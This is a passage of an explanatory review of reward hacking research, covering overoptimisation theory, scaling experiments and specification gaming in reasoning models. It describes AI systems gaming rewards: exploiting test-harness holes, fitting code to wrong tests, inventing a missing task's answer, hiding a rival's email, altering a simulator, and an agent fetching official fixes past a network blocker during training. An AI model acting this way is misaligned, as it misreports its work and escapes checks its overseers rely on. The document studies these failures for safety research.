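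The researchers tested the explanation in small simulated environments, such as grids and trees, with randomly generated rewards. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of about 30,000 experiments. That figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for real systems. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it reduced true reward by an average of 10 to 44 percent, depending on the environment, because it often stopped runs that would have kept improving.

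The rule also needs a reliable limit on θ, and a developer who sets the limit too low can lose the protection entirely. Developers could estimate θ if they have an expensive way to measure the true reward, such as expert judgement. In large environments, it is also hard to calculate how often a policy takes each action.

### What additional comparisons can buy

Collecting more comparisons should make the reward model more accurate and so delay the decline. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the benefit did not follow a simple formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. A single pass through four times as much data helped substantially, but four passes through the same data were no better than one.

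Aouad and colleagues have since derived a law. In their model of normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. If the developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of K nats, the average gain over the starting policy can be at most

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Apart from constants, the gain grows as the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

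The proof that no policy can do better treats the two limits separately. The limit set by K is the bound σ√(2K) already described, which holds because raising the average of a normal distribution by Δ takes a divergence of at least Δ²/(2σ²) nats. For the data limit, M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and an answer outside the data is worth only the average, so the policy can do no better than the best of the roughly 2pM relevant answers in the data. The best of N normal draws exceeds the average by at most about σ√(2 log N), and setting N to 2pM gives the data limit.

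To prove that a policy can nearly reach this limit, the researchers take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which uses all M comparisons and gives a full ranking. For each prompt, the policy draws about e^K of the relevant answers at random and picks the highest-ranked. The policy stays within K nats and gains about σ√(2 × min{K, log(p√(2M))}). Because the data cover √(2M) answers instead of 2M, the logarithm is about half as large, so the two bounds differ by a factor of about √2 at most. With noisy comparisons, ranking answers by their share of wins gives nearly the same result once there are enough comparisons.

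The law implies steeply diminishing returns. Ignoring constants, and with K large enough not to matter, going from 10,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons raises log M from 9.2 to 13.8. A hundred times as much data therefore multiplies the attainable gain by √1.5, an increase of about 22 percent. Doubling the gain available from 10,000 comparisons would take 10¹⁶ comparisons. But the constants can matter. If only one answer in a hundred is relevant to a given prompt, the same hundredfold increase in data raises the gain by about 41 percent.

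The formula also suggests optimising until K is about log(pM), since a smaller value wastes some of the data and a larger one risks overoptimisation. With a hundred times as many comparisons, K should rise by only about 4.6 nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested the data half of the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. A straight line in √(log M) explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in this peak. When noise changed a third of the labels, the line explained about 95 to 96 percent. Lines in M or √M fit much worse. An idealised form of reinforcement learning, which reweighted the sampled answers instead of training a policy, gave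 similar results.

The experiment is good evidence that returns to feedback diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. Over this range, √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 and is almost a straight-line function of log M. Plain log M fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy, although the square root fitted significantly better for the two larger ones when the labels had no noise. Each fit also had a free starting level and slope, so the high percentages don't confirm the 22 percent figure.

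The experiment also didn't reproduce the mechanism in the proof. In the theory, comparisons give no information about answers outside the data. Every test prompt in the experiment was new, so the proxies succeeded by generalising, which the theory doesn't model. Gold rewards on the four prompts that the researchers examined were also skewed rather than normally distributed. The law may therefore hold even where its assumptions don't, though the proof can't explain why it would.

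The theory does not explain why true performance falls either. The proxy in the proof scores each answer by its expected true reward given the data, and optimising such a proxy harder makes true performance level off. True performance can fall only if the proxy's scores differ from that expected reward.

### When most outcomes are worse than doing nothing

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use a similar model in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* but reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They consider an agent that knows its environment fully and maximises a fixed proxy that scores only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. Random behaviour is harmless in their model because causing serious damage takes skill. For example, a robot with random controls falls over and lies still, but a superintelligent robot with a random goal would rearrange the world to achieve that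 goal.

Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two cases. Marklund and colleagues proved that performance can stay above the threshold only if the proxy contains at least D/a bits of information about the true reward. Here a is the chance that a capable agent can bring about the easiest outcome to reach, and D grows with the information needed to identify one safe outcome. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the proxy must in effect identify about 1/a safe ones to be likely to include one the agent can reach.

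Suppose the best outcome is worth 1, the safety threshold is 0.5 and an agent with an arbitrary goal typically achieves 0.001. D is then about 4 bits. If a is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. A comparison supplies at most one bit, so this requires at least 4 billion comparisons. These figures are invented, and the researchers expect the real requirement to be far larger. They suggest that for an agent that runs a company's software, describing a single outcome might take terabytes.

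The bound assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another, although people's preferences clearly generalise. Marklund and colleagues extended it to groups of outcomes with equal value and argued that little changes, because similar outcomes should be about equally easy to reach. This is plausible for narrow groups, but a capable agent can nearly always reach some outcome in a broad group, such as all those in which a power grid keeps running, and the bound then becomes small. The amount of feedback needed for safety therefore depends largely on how well a reward model generalises, which the theorem does not settle.

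They also proved that limited optimisation can help. However few bits the proxy contains, there is some proxy that improves on the best uninformed policy when optimised weakly enough, provided that some of the policies that look equally good in advance are actually better than others. Optimising the same proxy more strongly can then be catastrophic, so true performance can again rise and then fall.

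The two models differ mainly in how bad they assume a mistake is. Aouad and colleagues assume that an answer chosen for no good reason is as good as the starting policy's average answer, so excessive optimisation of a good proxy wastes effort but does no harm. Marklund and colleagues assume that an outcome chosen for no good reason is much worse than leaving things alone. The first assumption seems reasonable for a chatbot choosing among its own typical answers, but the second better fits an agent that can make large changes to the world.

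### Policies that manipulate the grader

Most of these theories treat the proxy's errors as fixed and assume that optimisation finds them blindly. They don't cover a policy that understands how its grader works and deliberately manipulates it, which Manheim and Garrabrant list as the adversarial effect.

Both theories could fail. In Kwa and colleagues' analysis, how far a policy must diverge to exploit an error depends on how rarely the starting policy would have written the answer. A model that knows what persuades its grader may already write such answers fairly often, so it would need to diverge little to exploit them. The data limit in Aouad and colleagues' law assumes that the policy learns about the rewards only from the comparisons. A language model that has learned from its training text what people value could exceed that limit. It could equally use knowledge of what graders overlook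 to raise its proxy score without raising its true reward.

Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule needs an estimate of the angle between the proxy and the true reward for a known set of actions. If the agent discovers that it can edit its own tests, that set grows and the old estimate may no longer hold. Marklund and colleagues come closest to covering this case, since their agent knows its environment fully. In one example, a coding agent manages a power grid and earns reward for avoiding outages and passing simulated safety tests. The agent loosens the sensor limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes.

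## Do larger models exploit flawed rewards more?

Researchers can test directly whether capability increases hacking by training networks of different sizes on the same flawed reward with the same method. Gao and colleagues found little difference between two policies. Other experiments cover more sizes and other kinds of reward, but their results conflict.

### Nine flawed rewards in four simulations

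In 2022, Pan and colleagues ran the first systematic experiment. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting social-distancing rules during an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each reward, they trained networks of different sizes and measured the true reward each one earned. The largest network had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task.

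In the best-known case, cars join a highway from a ramp. Most of them simulate human drivers, going as fast as they can and braking when they get too close to the car in front. The network sets the acceleration of a few automated cars, using the position and speed of each one and of the cars directly ahead of and behind it. The designer wants a short average commute but rewards a high average speed.

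Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, while larger networks learned to stop the automated cars on the ramp. The average speed rose because the cars on the highway far outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to slow down. But the average commute became much longer because the passengers on the ramp were stuck there.

A hypothetical example shows how average speed and average journey time can both rise. Suppose 20 cars are on a 1,500-metre stretch of highway and one is on the ramp. If it merges, all 21 cars average 25 metres per second and take 60 seconds. If it waits, the other 20 average 30 metres per second and take 50 seconds, but the waiting car is still on the ramp when the simulation ends after 10 minutes. Waiting therefore raises the average speed from 25 to 28.6 metres per second, but also raises the average journey time from 60 seconds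 to at least 76.

| Task | Flaw in the reward | Effect of larger networks on true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No fall |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Sudden fall |
| Epidemic | Gives health costs too little weight | No fall |
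| Epidemic | Leaves out political cost | Sudden fall |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No fall |
| Riverraid | Rewards survival without shooting, not the game score | No fall |
| Diabetes | Uses health risk instead of treatment cost | Gradual fall |

True reward fell as network size grew in five of the nine cases, and in four of them it fell suddenly, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. The kind of flaw seems to matter. True reward fell in one of the four cases where the flawed reward included the right goals with the wrong weights, and in four of the five where the flawed reward left out a goal, used the wrong quantity or covered only part of the road.

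The diabetes case counts as a failure only because the researchers used financial cost as the true reward. Larger networks gave more insulin and reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. But the extra insulin, at $0.32 a unit, cost more than it saved in emergency visits, at $1,350 each. A patient who cared mainly about health would prefer the larger network.

Larger networks did no harm in Riverraid when the reward favoured staying alive and shooting as little as possible. They flew better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints and scored more points in the game. But some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

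Pan and colleagues also tested three other measures of capability: training time, precision of actions and quality of observations. The results did not always match those for model size. In Riverraid, a proxy reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement did no harm as networks grew, but with longer training the true reward first rose and then fell. In the traffic task, the true reward fell when the network could set acceleration more precisely. It also fell slightly in the epidemic task when more testing gave the network better information about infections. The proxy reward stayed about the same in the traffic and epidemic tasks, so the agents had settled on worse policies with similar proxy scores rather than getting better at the proxy.

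Most of the proxies were not obviously bad. The researchers compared proxy and true rewards over 30 simulated runs of each network they checked, and the two were usually positively correlated, even where hacking occurred. The exception was the highway reward based on average speed, where the correlation was negative, so the most famous example of hacking that grows with model size comes from an unusually poor proxy.

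Reward hacking was also hard to detect. Pan and colleagues tried to flag bad networks by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted network. On the average-speed task, two detectors that used the mean difference in behaviour ranked a bad network as more suspicious than an acceptable one only 53 and 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A detector that used the range of differences reached 71 percent but did little better than guessing on another traffic task.

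### Were the falls really sudden?

With few networks spread over a wide range of sizes, a steep but gradual decline could easily look like a sudden break. The paper doesn't state how many random starting points the researchers used at each size. For five of the tasks, their detection benchmark lists between 10 and 23 networks, after they removed those with ambiguous results. They estimated each traffic network's true reward from only five simulated runs.

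The choice of measure can also create a jump. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued this about language models in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). According to the summary in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), an all-or-nothing score can jump even when the underlying chance of success improves smoothly. For example, a problem might take ten steps and count as solved only if every step is right. As accuracy on each step rises from 80 to 90, 95 and 99 percent, the share of problems solved rises from 11 to 35, 60 and 90 percent. When Schaeffer and colleagues replotted reported jumps with continuous measures, most became smooth curves.

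This argument doesn't explain the highway result, because commute time is a continuous measure and the driving changed from merging to waiting. It applies more to experiments that count an attempt as a hack only when its scores cross a cut-off.

Some jumps in ability also remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on multiple-choice exams in three ways, including by the probability they assigned to the correct answer. All three scores began to improve only once pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment on learning facts in which even validation loss, a continuous measure, showed a sharp transition with model size. These results show that abilities can have real thresholds, but they don't cover reward hacking.

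Chance is a more serious problem for the highway result. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes training many copies of the same models with different random seeds and testing them on tasks such as adding longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes, the copies fell into a group that did well and a group that did badly. With one seed per size, a researcher could get either a sudden jump or a smooth line by luck.

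The same could happen on the ramp. Suppose the chance of learning to block it rises steadily from 10 percent in the smallest networks to 90 percent in the largest. Each network still either merges or waits, so a graph with one network per size would show jumps, and different random seeds would put them at different sizes. Estimating the chance at each size to within a standard error of 10 percentage points would take about 25 networks per size.

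The difference may not help a developer much if they can afford only one large training run. A steadily rising chance of a bad policy is a useful warning only if the developer trains many small copies and counts how many go wrong.

### Sycophancy and model size

The early evidence from language models concerned sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Sycophancy can be reward hacking, because a model can earn a higher score by agreeing if human raters prefer agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) credits Perez and colleagues (2022) with finding that larger language models more often repeat a user's preferred answer. Wei and colleagues reported the same trend in Google's PaLM models in 2023.

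Later results mostly don't show this trend. A blog post, *openai base models are not sycophantic at any size*, tested OpenAI's base models, which are trained only to predict text. Two of them, davinci and davinci-002, agreed with the user 56.7 and 52.6 percent of the time on questions with two possible answers, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), larger models held their position for more turns and changed it less often when a user kept disagreeing.

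*SycoPhantasy* (2026) reports that among small models scoring images of fantasy characters, the larger ones were less sycophantic (a correlation of −0.96), though the stated significance level implies a sample of only about six models. In *SyPS* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter model was the least sensitive to social cues in the prompt, but models with 7 to 14 billion parameters varied widely. Both comparisons use released models, which differ in much more than size.

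Sycophancy may not be a response to reward. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) followed five model lineages across 13 checkpoints. A claim in the prompt shifted the answers of every base model, even though base models have not been trained on a reward. Base models largely did not drop a correct answer when the user objected, but every model with further training showed this behavior.

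*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) concludes that sycophancy arises mainly in pretraining and in supervised fine-tuning, where models learn to imitate example answers, rather than in training on human preferences. If so, a change in sycophancy with model size is weak evidence about whether larger models are better at exploiting rewards.

### Code and rubrics

Larger models clearly hacked more in a coding experiment. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained Qwen2.5 models on competition programming problems and rewarded them for the share of tests they passed. They deliberately left three holes in the test set-up. A program could return an object that compares as equal to anything, exit before a test failed, or add a file that changes how the tests run. They measured the true reward with a complete test suite, and counted a solution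 as a hack if it scored at least 80 percent on the flawed tests and less than 10 percent on the complete ones.

By the end of training, 8 percent of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's solutions were hacks, compared with 48 percent at 7 billion and 65 percent at 14 billion. Beigi and colleagues describe this as a threshold, but three sizes are too few to distinguish a threshold from a smooth curve. The odds of a hack rose about 2.9-fold per doubling in size from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and about 2-fold from 7 to 14 billion, which fits a steep curve that gradually levels off.

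The comparison may not be entirely fair either. The figures for the 7-billion-parameter model match those the paper gives for a base model, whereas the main 14-billion-parameter runs used a model tuned to follow instructions. The set-up also includes a 32-billion-parameter model, but the paper gives no result for it.

The researchers also tested how well each trained model understood exploits. For each hacked solution, they asked the model whether it was correct, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and how it could pass without solving the problem. The smallest model answered all three questions well for 10 percent of the solutions, compared with 62 and 78 percent for the larger ones. This suggests that the smallest model hacked less because it seldom recognised the flaws. Causation could also run the other way, since a model that hardly hacks during training has less chance to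 learn how exploits work.

Models that understood an exploit didn't always use it. Llama 3 8B Instruct, from another model family, scored highest on the questions (82 percent) but hacked 48 percent of the time. That was no more than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in the size comparison.

Models of almost the same size can also respond very differently to the same training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models on number puzzles with a reward they could exploit, then tested them on ordinary programming problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a hacking rate of 38 percent and Qwen3-8B reached 17 percent.

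In an experiment with written answers, larger models hacked the reward about as much as smaller ones or less, depending on the measure. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. A weak AI verifier, GPT-4o-mini, marked which criteria each answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The researchers used three stronger models as reference judges.

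Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria that the verifier had begun to credit. All three judges rejected about 39 percent of this new credit at first, and the share rose by about 25 percentage points at every model size. But the larger models scored higher with the judges, while all three model sizes reached similar scores with the weak verifier, so the gap between proxy and reference scores was smaller for the larger models.

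Changing the verifier had a much clearer effect. The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, which agreed with the judges on 92 percent of medical criteria, compared with 83 percent for GPT-4o-mini. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rejected share of new credit stayed between 15 and 21 percent and did not rise during training.

### Training on images and text

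Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that larger models hacked less in their experiment, reported in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which take images as well as text, to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. One reward depended only on whether the model refused and whether the request was risky. A better one also compared the answer's wording with a reference answer. Another added credit for mentioning things in the image, checked by keyword matching. A much larger model judged which outputs were hacks, such as needless refusals and generic answers.

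| Reward | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| With reference answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| With image keywords as well | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

The scoring rule helps to explain the decline. With the refusal-only reward, refusing a risky request earned 3 points and answering it lost 3. Answering a harmless request earned 1.5 and refusing it lost 1.5. If a model puts the chance of risk at p, refusing earns

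3p − 1.5(1 − p)

on average, and answering earns the same amount with the opposite sign. Refusing therefore pays whenever p is above one third. In the training data, 36 percent of requests were risky, so a model that couldn't tell them apart would do best by refusing everything. A model that could tell them apart would have no reason to refuse a harmless request. Larger models may therefore have hacked less because they were better at the task.

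A stress test by Yao and colleagues fits this explanation. They gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, whatever the request, and deducted points for most other responses, so recognising harmless requests no longer helped. They trained models of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters with three reinforcement learning algorithms. The hacking rate stayed between 48 and 53 percent with GRPO, the algorithm from the main experiment, and between 67 and 68 percent with RLOO. With DAPO, it fell from 67 to 46 percent as models grew.

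Size also didn't prevent other damage. After the 32-billion-parameter model was trained with the refusal-only reward, the judge rated 54.9 percent of its answers as worse than before, compared with 26.4 percent after training with the reference-answer reward. The refusal-only reward ignored what an answer contained and subtracted a little for every word, which may have encouraged short, generic answers.

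The clean test set had only 320 requests, so each hacking rate has a standard error of about two or three percentage points. The difference between 8 and 32 billion parameters with the refusal-only reward could therefore be due to chance. All the models came from one family. The judge also counted needless refusals that a model already made before reinforcement learning, so larger models may have had lower rates partly because they made fewer of these refusals to begin with.

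### A reversal at 70 billion parameters

The largest models in these controlled experiments showed a different pattern. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) studied training methods that make a model's answers more consistent with each other. In a typical version, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a rule picks one, and the developer trains the model on the chosen answers. The method is cheap because no human has to check the answers, but it can reinforce bad behavior the model already has.

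The researchers first trained models to reward hack, using examples such as hard-coding the answers to tests or choosing a lenient grader. They then applied five consistency methods and measured hacking again. In models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, hacking fell in 58 percent of runs. At 70 billion parameters, it fell in none of ten runs and rose by an average of 23 percentage points.

The ten large runs were not independent, because they came from two versions of one model, each with five methods and a single random seed. If they had been independent, each with a 58 percent chance of reducing hacking, all ten would fail to reduce it about once in 6,000 times. If the outcome depended mostly on the starting model, the result is closer to two failures in two attempts, which would happen by chance about 18 percent of the time.

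Training also differed by model size. The 70-billion-parameter models made 20 passes through the data at half the learning rate of the smaller models, which made three. The longer training could have made the hacking behavior more stable regardless of model size.

Africa and Mani suggest that larger models hack more coherently, so the behaviour persists across different answers to the same prompt. They also suggest that the scores used to choose answers may favour sophisticated exploits at larger sizes, but their measurements give little support to this second idea. For one method at 70 billion parameters, the share of hacks varied only between 47 and 56 percent across score bands, too little to explain a rise of 23 points.

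Not every bad behaviour was harder to remove from larger models. The same methods reduced emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful examples produces wider harmful behaviour, in all ten runs at 70 billion parameters but in only 61 percent of smaller runs. The hacking result also concerns whether a model keeps a behaviour it has already learned, so it doesn't show that larger models are more likely to discover exploits when they train on a flawed reward.

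### What size predicts when the reward stays fixed

Even with the reward fixed, size alone does not predict whether hacking will rise or fall. In the coding experiment, the exploits required some understanding that the smallest model mostly lacked. In the image experiment, any model could refuse, but larger ones probably had less need to. Under the same reward, hacking could rise as models learn to exploit it, then fall once they can solve the task honestly.

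Reward quality often predicted how much a model hacked better than its size did. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model with the reference-answer reward hacked less often (16.6 percent) than a 32-billion-parameter model with the refusal-only reward (18.3 percent). Comparisons of commercial models can't separate the effect of reward quality from that of size.

A low hacking rate in a small model is therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe for a larger one. Developers could learn more by showing the small model how to exploit the reward and training it again. If the model then hacks most of the time, its earlier rate was low because it had not found the flaw, and a larger model might find it without help.

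## Does more reinforcement learning make models exploit more?

Developers turn a language model into a reasoning model by adding a long stage of reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics and programming problems with automatic checks. If a check has a flaw, this training can reward the model for exploiting it, and the model may continue to exploit similar flaws after release. Testing the same model before and after the training is a simple way to look for this effect.

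In the *Countdown-Code* experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacking rate rose from 3 to 38 percent, but part of that increase may have come from the stage before reinforcement learning, in which the model imitated example solutions. Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 3 percent after imitation to 17 percent after reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning clearly mattered for this model. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes similar results from four "vulnerability games" with loopholes such as access to the reward or self-grading. Models often learned to use the loopholes without being told to.

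These experiments show that models can learn exploitation from a flawed reward, but not how much of it they learn in ordinary training, because developers try to fix the flaws they know about.

### Eight chances to cheat

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, studied released models in eight settings.

| Setting | What counts as an exploit |
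|---|---|
| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| Programming, easy | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong output |
| Programming, hard | The same, with harder problems |
| Customer service | Withholding a feedback link more often from hostile customers than from friendly ones |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival assistant |
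| Sales | Reaching a quota by logging an invalid sale |
| Multiple choice, revealed score | Choosing a wrong answer that the prompt describes as high-scoring |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Choosing a bad action that the prompt links to high reward |

In the data-entry setting, the model works at a command line to complete several tasks, described in separate text files, and save the answers in a results file. One of the text files is empty. The user mentions a script that will check the work. The model can open this script, which checks only that every task has an answer in the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the script and wrote a summary of an article that did not exist. An honest model would have skipped the task or reported the problem.

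The programming settings use problems from LiveCodeBench, a public collection. For each problem, the researchers had another model change one test so it expected a subtly wrong output. The model being evaluated gets three attempts and sees the expected and actual outputs after each one. A correct program fails the altered test, so the model can pass every test only by fitting its program to the wrong output.

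Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues chose exploits that mostly need little skill. This let them compare weak and strong models, but they may have missed more complex cheating. Every leading model they tested exploited most of the settings at least sometimes. Grok 4 exploited them most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often.

### Four models before and after reasoning training

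To study the effect of training, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models with publicly available weights:

- DeepSeek V3 and R1
- Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2
- Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B
- OLMo-3-32B-Think-SFT and OLMo-3-32B-Think

In all four pairs, the model with more reinforcement learning had the higher exploit rate. The relative increases ranged from 32 percent for the OLMo pair to 170 percent, with the DeepSeek pair at 56 percent. A 170 percent increase would, for example, raise an exploit rate from 10 percent to 27 percent.

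The exploit rate, averaged over models, rose in seven of the eight settings. It rose by an average of 301 percent in the three coding settings, which include data entry, and by 43 percent in the other five. Much of these models' training used code, so they may have practised similar exploits there. They may also have generalised from harmless problem-solving. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they had no access to the training environments.

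The coding figure probably exaggerates the change in the models' willingness to cheat. Some of the earlier models struggled to make progress in the more complicated settings, such as data entry, and so could not reach the exploit. Similarly, a programming solution counts as an exploit only if it passes every test, so a weak model that fits its program to a test's wrong answer but fails one of the valid tests isn't counted as cheating.

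Percentage increases also tend to be larger when the starting rate is low. Suppose the exploit rate rose from 2 to 18 percent of attempts in one coding setting, an 800 percent increase, and by 60 and 43 percent in the other two. The average increase would be 301 percent, even though two of the settings changed about as much as the non-coding ones. These numbers are invented, but one large increase can strongly affect an average over only three settings.

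The 43 percent increase outside coding is therefore better evidence that the models became more inclined to exploit. Almost any language model can pick an answer that the prompt describes as high-scoring, so greater skill can't easily explain the increase.

The change is harder to attribute to reinforcement learning alone. The later OLMo model also went through direct preference optimisation, and DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on examples of written-out reasoning as well as training it with rewards. The earlier OLMo model's developers had trained it to imitate reasoning by R1 and QwQ-32B, which were both trained with reinforcement learning. It may have picked up some of their behaviour, which would help to explain why the OLMo pair differed least.

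The later models in the other three pairs also reason at length before they answer, while the earlier ones do not. This extra reasoning could raise the exploit rate regardless of what the training rewarded. The researchers noticed that the later models more often mentioned facts that make cheating possible, such as the weakness of the data-entry script. They couldn't determine whether the earlier models missed these facts or just didn't write them down.

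### More reasoning in the same model

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues varied how long each of six models reasoned, which kept each model's training fixed. They compared reasoning limits of 2,480 and 16,000 tokens for the two Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, they used the developers' own "low" and "high" settings.

All six models exploited more at high effort than at low effort. If effort made no difference and the models were independent, all six would exploit more at high effort about once in 64 times. But the differences were small, and the error bars overlapped for three models. The OpenAI models showed the largest effect.

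Every model departed from the average trend in at least one setting, where more reasoning reduced exploitation. In the sales setting, the Claude models logged fewer invalid sales when they reasoned more, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro logged more of them. With reasoning turned off, the Claude models exploited at least as often as at high effort, so they exploited least with a little reasoning.

Longer reasoning could plausibly increase or reduce exploitation, because it helps a model discover exploits but also gives it time to reconsider a shortcut it would otherwise have taken. The weak overall effect makes it less likely that longer reasoning explains the whole difference between the four pairs, but doesn't rule it out, because none of the models in the effort experiment belongs to those pairs.

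Instructions often had a larger effect than reasoning effort. When the researchers told models to skip any data-entry task they couldn't solve, the exploit rate fell to 7 percent for Grok 4 and below 3 percent for every other model. Telling models not to use a particular exploit brought the exploit rate close to zero on sales tasks but had less effect on programming tasks. So some of the cheating came from models that could easily have behaved differently. But developers can't write an instruction against a particular exploit if they don't know about it.

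### Exploits that appear late in training

Comparing finished models doesn't show what happens during a training run. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes such a run, in which Alibaba's Qwen team trained a model to fix bugs in real software projects. The tasks came from GitHub projects whose official fixes were already public. A copy of a project may even contain the fix in its stored history, where an agent can find it with a single command. Before training, the team removed the links and labels that lead to later versions.

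That worked at first, but in the later stages of reinforcement learning, the agent began to reconnect its copy of the project to GitHub, download a fresh copy or fetch the history by other means. Agents need network access to install software and read documentation, so the team kept it and blocked any command that contained both a link to a code repository and a word associated with downloading. They also told the agent that the action was forbidden. After improving this blocker, they inspected the agent's attempts by hand and concluded that hacking had effectively disappeared.

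The report plots scores on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of bug-fixing tasks, against training steps with and without the blocker. Without the blocker, a rising score combines real progress with copied fixes. The report gives no hacking rate, so these curves can't show how quickly the copying spread or whether it would have levelled off. They do show that a setup can be adequate early in a run and inadequate later, with the same task and starting model.

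The Qwen team attributes the new exploits to growing capability, but in the run with the blocker, the agent's average attempt also grew from 50 to 130 turns. More turns give an agent more chances to try unusual commands, so persistence may have mattered as well as skill. The team's success with the blocker also depends on recognising exploits by eye, and the team could have missed one that looked like ordinary work.

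### Particular tricks or a general aim?

A model that learns to download official fixes may have learned only that trick, or it may have learned to work out how its answers will be graded and do whatever earns a high grade. Researchers call the second possibility reward-seeking, and it is more worrying because it would carry over to tasks where nobody has yet found the flaw. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current cheating as "somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like a general motive to do well in training and evaluations.

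A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one are hard to tell apart by their ordinary behaviour, because they give the same answers when the grader rewards what the developer wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader.

If the prompt stated the grader's preference, the model might not believe a strange claim, or it might recognise the situation as a test and choose the answer that looks good. The researchers therefore gave the model beliefs about the grader's preferences by training it on invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The documents described what people and graders preferred but never how AI models behaved, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

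Their method works as follows:

1. Choose a harmless feature of computer code that can go either of two ways, such as building a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension.
2. Train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops.
3. Train another copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

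If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent, the gap is 50 percentage points, which means the model favors the grader over users. A negative gap means it favors users.

The opposed beliefs are essential because, when the researchers described only one preference at a time in early trials, models guessed that everyone else shared it. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must want to obey the law, and used comprehensions.

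The researchers checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method mostly identified each version's target. It failed in part for the user-pleasing version, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The original model had already leaned that way, and this version had learned its new aim least well of the three.

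They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run trained the model for capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three code features, two directions of preference and six pairings of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. The preference for the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. Preferences between the other authorities changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to any authority it read about.

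The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping promises, but the results were mixed on two other tasks. Later checkpoints might have recalled the documents better, which would widen a preference for the grader that the early checkpoint already had. Højmark and colleagues found that neither this nor the later checkpoints' longer reasoning adequately explained the trend.

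### When honesty depends on the grader

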